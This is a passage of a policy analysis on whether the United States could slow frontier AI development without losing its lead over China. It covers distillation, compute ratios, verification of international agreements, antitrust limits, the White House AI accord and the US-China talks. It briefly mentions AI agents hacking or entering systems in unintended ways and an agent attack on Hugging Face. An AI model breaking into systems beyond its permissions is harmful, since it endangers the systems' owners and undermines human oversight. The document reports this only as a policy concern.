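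### What China gains by following

These lags don't show how well China would do alone. Chinese developers benefit from *drafting*, or following closely behind American ones. The best-known way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American developers now spend more than half their compute on training models by trial and error, and a rival can copy the results with far less compute, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

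Chinese developers can also wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, or adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following.

The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. At that rate, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation helps China as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs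 on American chips* makes the same comparison.

The distillation figure is weaker than the rest because it rests partly on a few experiments that DeepSeek published. ChinaTalk's own total is higher because it includes the other kinds of drafting. ChinaTalk also suggests that the true American lead is probably about two months longer than release dates indicate, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

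The size of the compute gap is uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's AI compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. The Institute for Progress compared laboratories instead of countries and counted the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers also disagree about how long a lead extra compute provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while the rule above implies about 11 months.

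### The argument from compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage is its roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, not its few months' lead in research. He uses *pacing* to mean running frontier research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

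His argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research, because chips then run the researchers as well as the experiments. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If both had equally capable AI, the American laboratory might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute ratio, because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks. If the square-root rule holds, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. With 57 percent, it would be 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow while it held back.

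The historical record doesn't obviously fit this rule. If American research were already 1.9 times as fast, China would fall almost another month behind every month, but the gap has stayed within a fairly narrow range for years. Drafting may have cancelled out the American advantage, or AI may still do too little of the research for the rule to apply. Compute may also matter less than Parrack thinks.

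He also argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could use its chips to run about nine times as many copies as China, as workers or as defenders against Chinese AI. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If five American laboratories each matched it, the United States would have 13 times as much. Heim similarly argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that total compute matters more than who has the better model at a given moment.

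Parrack adds that pacing may not slow a company much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier company might have avoided some of those setbacks. But delays of a few months at one company aren't enough evidence that careful development is faster overall.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats this as the main question, because a single well-supplied laboratory might be enough to match American models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five American companies share nine units of compute equally and one Chinese project gets all of China's one unit. Each American company has 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, its research is 1.3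 times as fast, and it loses that advantage if it cuts its research compute by more than 44 percent.

Pooling all its chips for research would leave China with none for AI Plus. Parrack thinks that if China put only half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own. In the example above, the fraction is 28 percent. Chinese compute is also hard to combine, because it includes Huawei chips, Nvidia gaming cards and servers that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore and Norway. CSIS expects that by 2030 a single frontier model could require millions of chips. The United States could pool its compute too, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but only if the government overrode competing companies.

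Slowing down would be much riskier if export controls failed. American companies and their suppliers make about 50 times as much AI compute as China does, 80,000 Hours reports, but China also uses American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent the largest share. If looser controls let China quadruple its compute, the lead that American laboratories get from compute would fall from 13 months to 6.5. The lead would shrink by that much however fast the United States moved, but a slower pace would give China more time to install the chips.

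Enforcement seems to work when governments try. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Since Washington tightened its rules on renting in November 2026, Zhipu has postponed releases because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei can't yet fill the gap. Its forthcoming chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and AI Futures Project expects China's main chipmaker to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

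The last danger is that the United States misjudges its lead and loses it by accident. Suppose China gets two months ahead before anyone notices. An American laboratory that returned to full compute and worked 1.9 times as fast as China would catch up in a little over two months. A cap on compute is safer here than a complete halt, because the staff and chips are still in place when the company speeds up again. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If China had used its lead to automate research, its better AI could outweigh the American advantage in chips.

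### Limiting development or delaying release

ChinaTalk distinguishes pacing from a milder policy in which companies build models at full speed but test them longer before release. The two policies affect China differently.

A limit on development slows progress in the best American models, but less than it sounds, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. The table shows the lead, in months, that American laboratories would eventually have if they cut their compute and kept it at the lower level. It assumes that they start with a 16-fold advantage in compute and uses the rule that a doubling is worth 3.25 months.

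| American compute kept | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since China has less to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. The table supports that conclusion for a cut of a half, but a cut of three-quarters would leave very little room for error.

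Delaying releases differs from slowing development because American laboratories keep improving their unreleased models. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models gives China six months of progress, and American companies start holding their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

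How much China slows depends on how much it relies on released models. Suppose that before the six-month delay, American companies released models as soon as they were ready and China was seven months behind. The table shows China's lag some time after the delay takes effect.

| Progress China loses | Lag behind the best released American model | Lag behind the best unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
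| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| None | 1 month | 7 months |

The lead in released models survives in full only if Chinese progress is delayed by the same amount. Even then, it would shrink at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already released. The lead in unreleased models never shrinks in this example. That lead matters most if governments fear a secret breakthrough, while customers care more about the lead in released models.

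If China would be 13.5 months behind on its own, the delay can't push it back further than that. With a ten-month delay, it would be only 3.5 months behind the best released model. A delay also doesn't stop spies, or researchers who take ideas with them when they change jobs.

### A tied rival or a longer lead

Many people who want the United States to slow down also want it to stop China from copying American models through distillation, but these two aims partly conflict. Some compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, and think China would slow down if the United States did. If China could no longer copy American models, it would fall further behind, but it would also no longer slow down when the United States did.

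Suppose American companies work at half speed for a year and make six months' progress. If China starts seven months behind and depends entirely on copying, it slows down too and stays about seven months behind. If copying has already stopped and China starts 13 months behind, it makes a full year's progress and also ends up seven months behind. The bad case for the United States is that China starts seven months behind and doesn't need to copy, because it would then end up only one month behind.

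American companies are trying to stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk notes that coding is especially hard to protect because customers can see the steps a model takes even if its reasoning is hidden.

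ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models, because copying would help ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to overtake anyone. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, fear of angering the White House was another reported reason. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind because of the decision, which is some evidence that copying helps a great deal.

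### The case that slowing would hand China the lead

The Trump administration opposes slowing down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". He also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which seems to conflict with that view, since doubling China's compute would gain it about three months. His worry could still be reasonable, because if AI starts to speed up AI research, a month near that point could matter far more than a month today. CNAS (2026) warns that China is keeping the gains it makes from each generation of American models just as that point approaches.

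China may also depend less on American models than the distillation estimates imply. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to make a central part of language models much cheaper to run. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks one company tracks, at a fifth of the American price. ChinaTalk replies that such discoveries spread to American laboratories as well, and that having fewer chips is no advantage in finding better methods. This reply is a good reason to doubt that China will overtake the United States through ingenuity alone, but it is weaker evidence that China would stop improving if American companies slowed down.

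Parrack accepts that espionage could erase the lead at any speed. Unlike people who want to race, he sees this as a reason to slow down, because doing so would give the companies time to improve their security. That seems right as long as they use the time for it. A company that slowed down but neglected security could have its best model stolen and then face a rival that wasn't slowing down.

Slower releases would cost American companies money they need to buy chips. Some experts told Geo News that temporary US restrictions on Anthropic's best models and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 increased demand in summer 2026 for a cheaper Chinese model, GLM-5.2 (*Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). ChinaTalk doubts that most of the lost revenue would go to Chinese laboratories. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI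 and Anthropic, so they would have to take a lot of business to match American spending.

Americans also worry about Chinese strengths outside model performance. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks talent, electricity and data matter little to the pace of frontier research. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful compute. Qian's larger complaint is that nobody in Washington could tell her how big a lead would be enough. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible.

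If the United States needed five months to notice a change and return to full speed, as in an earlier example, it would need to have a lead of at least five months left after slowing down. Most current estimates put its lead at four to ten months, so it's unclear whether the lead is long enough.

### What would settle the question

Better tests would narrow the range. Evaluators would need to give secret questions to both countries' best models, including unreleased ones, and date each model by when its developer finished it. A count of the chips each laboratory uses for research, including rented ones, would show whether the American advantage is closer to a factor of 3.5 or 16. Companies could also measure how much research slows when they give comparable teams less compute, since Parrack's argument depends on the answer.

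Whether China would slow down too is harder to measure, but the attempts to stop distillation are a natural experiment. If China's lag grows from about seven months to 13, much of its speed came from copying. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the lag could soon reach nine months. But the United States tightened its chip rules at almost the same time, so a wider gap after November 2026 could come from either change. ByteDance stopped distilling in July, so its results between then and the start of the new rules are better evidence. If it fell well behind Chinese rivals that had similar chips and kept distilling, China probably depends on American progress. If it kept up with them, the United States would probably lose about a month of its lead for every month it pauses.

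## Could rivals agree on restraint and check that it is kept?

Either side could slow down more safely if it knew the other was slowing down too. Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could give governments enough confidence. Aschenbrenner expects any agreement on superintelligence to be unstable because either side could break out of it. Who is right depends largely on what inspectors could see and how soon.

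### What an agreement has to do

Negotiators first need something definite to limit. Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so many proposals limit compute instead. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, placing extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Such a limit is clear, but it goes out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years developers can stay within the limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute.

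Each side also has to discover a breach while it can still respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons, aims to notice within a month if a country diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb. It allows up to a year for natural uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a weapon. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI.

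For AI, the time available to catch and stop a cheater would depend on how fast the cheater could finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project needs ten months to reach AGI. If inspectors take four months to find it and governments take three more to agree on a response, governments have three months left to stop it. If automated research shortens the project to five months, it finishes two months before governments agree on a response.

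Finally, rivals must expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. If a cheater gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* when its rival catches it in time, it should expect a net loss when the chance of being caught is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 10, that chance must be above 50 percent. If *G* is 90 and *L* is still 10, it must be above 90 percent. People who believe that the first AGI will decide everything therefore need nearly perfect inspections.

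Much weaker inspections can be enough if the two sides are in a trust game and mainly need reassurance. Suppose a side needs to be 75 percent sure that its rival is holding back before it will do the same, but is only 70 percent sure. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and never accuse an honest country, one clean inspection should make that side 82 percent sure, and restraint becomes its better choice.

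### What inspectors could see

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which agreements governments could check in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work.

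| Agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate what data centres compute** | No | Yes |
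| **Regulate AI weapons** | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

An agreement to slow the race to AGI would depend mostly on what the fourth row describes. Harack and colleagues would build the agreement around chips because inspectors can count and control physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. AI developers also need chips, and specialised chips work far better for AI than ordinary ones.

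A government can use satellites and spies to find a rival's large data centres and estimate their power supply, but it can't reliably tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need the host country's cooperation to learn that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also separates methods that need the host's cooperation from those that don't, and adds a third group that depends on rules about the hardware itself.

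Cooperation puts secrets at risk. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the ideal is to prove that a country is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. To do this, Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose devices inside each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust.

In such a system, the devices might record what the chips have done in a form the operator can't alter later. Inspectors would choose parts of the record at random, and the trusted data centre would repeat those calculations. It would report only whether the results matched and whether the work was within the rules, so neither side would see the other's models. If 1 percent of the recorded work broke the rules, inspectors making 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example.

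### What could stay hidden

Those checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A country would find it harder to prove that it has no secret data centre than to prove that a known one follows the rules. Inspectors could trace chips from the factory, since few companies can make advanced ones, but their count would never be perfect. Suppose they can account for 95 percent of a country's two million chips. The missing 100,000 might be broken or running a secret project. If such a project needs 400,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year, the missing chips will be enough in two years.

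Research into algorithms would be even harder to police. A few people can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a small number of chips. A limit on compute could therefore delay AGI considerably but could not prevent it forever. Negotiators would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection.

The five-year timeline is also a problem. Harack and colleagues were writing in 2025, and if governments start serious work only in 2027, full checks on data centres might not be ready until 2032. Some researchers expect AGI well before then. In the meantime, inspectors would need cruder rules. They can confirm that a data centre has no electricity, for instance, even if they can't tell what a running one is computing. The drawback of crude rules is that they stop more harmless work along with the dangerous work.

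Good inspections can't make a government keep its word, either. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the limits in its 2015 nuclear agreement, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway.

### Technology in return for restraint

A country that is behind has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it there. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) studies how the leader could make restraint worthwhile for the laggard. In the model, two states do research over many periods. Ordinary discoveries bring some immediate benefit, but deploying new technology can harm both states. The first to reach "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research.

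Whether the two states reach a deal depends on the gap between them. In an example with invented numbers, first place is worth 100 to either state and second place is worth nothing. If the laggard races, its own ordinary discoveries bring it a net gain of 10. If it accepts the deal, it gets shared technology worth 40, so it accepts only when its chance of winning the race is below 30 percent. The leader loses 15 by sharing. In return it is certain to come first and avoids a loss of 5 from accidents, so it offers the deal only when the laggard's chance of winning is above 10 percent.

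A laggard close behind the leader would therefore refuse the deal, because it has too good a chance of winning. One very far behind gets no offer, because the leader isn't worried about it, and it keeps racing for its ordinary discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that a deal requires a moderate gap when ordinary discoveries are valuable and much depends on coming first. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind can be persuaded to drop out.

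If the leader pays the laggard a single large sum in cash to stop racing, the laggard can use the money to go on racing. Regular payments also fail, because once the laggard has stopped its research for long enough, it can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses at the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

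Stafford and Trager find that deals in which the leader shares research can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader can't easily hide a discovery while selling products based on it. Measuring how much to share would be difficult, but they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager's precedent, like Aschenbrenner's, is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear help. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to join, though alliances also played a part. Critics of the treaty worry that this help has spread weapons technology. The danger would be greater with AI, because a model good enough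 to run a factory's software may also be good at AI research.

The United States and China may be too close in AI capability to make a deal. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. American measures to restrict chips and stop distillation could widen the gap until China preferred a deal, or so far that Washington saw no need to offer one. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard would accept restraint in return for older technology, but Trump did not ask for restraint.

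### A moratorium, a slower pace or a joint project

The best-known proposal for a moratorium is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

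The idea has some support in Congress. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta and once urged Congress to compete harder with China. Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

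The main objection to a moratorium is that it rewards cheating more than other agreements would, because once everyone else has stopped, a single secret project can win the race at its own pace. Supporters could answer that a large secret project is easier to recognise when no large project is legal. They would still have to decide how much compute a project can use before it is banned. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, so a cautious limit would have to be well below that amount, and would probably rule out some useful systems too.

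Pacing gives a cheater less of an advantage, because the honest side keeps working and can return to full speed quickly. Amodo argues in the newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that with the right tools both countries could pace automated AI development "without having to naively trust one another". The main difficulty is measurement. A laboratory allowed to use 30 percent of its chips for research could use 40 percent, and its data centre would look the same from outside because the other chips are busy serving customers. Inspectors would need the detailed records that Harack and colleagues think are still years away.

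Countries could also build AGI together. They already share the cost of particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory, and Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a case of states pooling resources that mattered to their security. A joint project is the easiest of the three proposals to check because members can see how it uses their contributions. But any member could use what it learned in a secret project of its own. The members would therefore need the same inspections as under a moratorium, and the leading country would have given away much of its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked.

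Pacing seems the most realistic first step, because governments could begin with rough limits and tighten them as inspections improved. A government that thinks AGI is a year or two away may reasonably object that there is no time to tighten limits gradually.

### Agreements between companies

Companies could begin before governments do. The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for tools to "help humanity deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a phrase Amodo repeats. A company can support such tools without slowing down.

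Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would take the same step. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

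OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic covers the step that slows development least. Embedded evaluators could still make later steps possible, because they would know how a company was using its chips and could confirm that it was keeping to a limit. To reassure competitors, the evaluators would need to be free to report a breach even if the company objected.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly can violate it even if nobody discusses prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

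Concern for safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. A society of professional engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition made them careless would be making a similar claim.

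Companies usually take less legal risk by agreeing on safety tests, or warning each other about dangerous behaviour, than by agreeing on a timetable for new models. Each company can also publish its own conditions for slowing down, as Anthropic has done, and then respond to what its rivals do. This is generally lawful without an agreement, although American regulators have sometimes treated an invitation to collude as an offence in itself.

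The government could remove most of the antitrust risk by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Congress could also exempt agreements on restraint from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president arrange voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims, though using it to slow an industry would be unusual.

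### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
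- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

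CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

These dates make the accord more than a statement of principle, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop models, so a company could meet every deadline and still race as hard as before. The accord may make each model less dangerous while leaving companies under as much pressure to build the next one quickly.

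### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

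The U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026" and called the subject AI. The choice of term would matter in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" in the administration's sense would cover an ordinary chatbot.

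The incident channel had no starting date when the White House announced it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. The attack on Hugging Face was such an incident.

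Before the November meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI themselves. News accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether officials held the session they had promised.

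Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in their conversation that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI.

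Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. When NBC asked what the minimum safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters.

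It was still a change for a president who had recently dismissed the need for guardrails. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit, but that talking could help each government understand the risks. Even without inspections, such talks could provide some of the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for restraint.

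### Which promises can outsiders check?

| Promise | What outsiders could confirm | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI companies will hire auditors by the end of 2026** | Whether each company has one | What the auditor finds, unless it can publish |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators** | Whether they are there | Whether they see everything important |
| **The United States and China will report AI incidents to each other** | Whether a channel exists | Which incidents a government keeps to itself |
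| **People will stay involved in military decisions** | Very little | Whether a commander really decides or just approves what the machine recommends |
| **The United States and China will create joint guardrails** | Nothing until they define them | Whether either side is complying |

The most specific promise from Shenzhen is therefore in the area that Harack and colleagues think is hardest to check. A government won't readily let its rival examine the software in its weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

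Data centres are a more promising place to build trust, but none of these commitments gives either country access to the other's data centres. The two governments could start, for example, by jointly testing inspection equipment in a data centre that holds no secrets. They could do this without limiting AI or trusting each other, and it would let inspections start sooner if they later decided to slow down.
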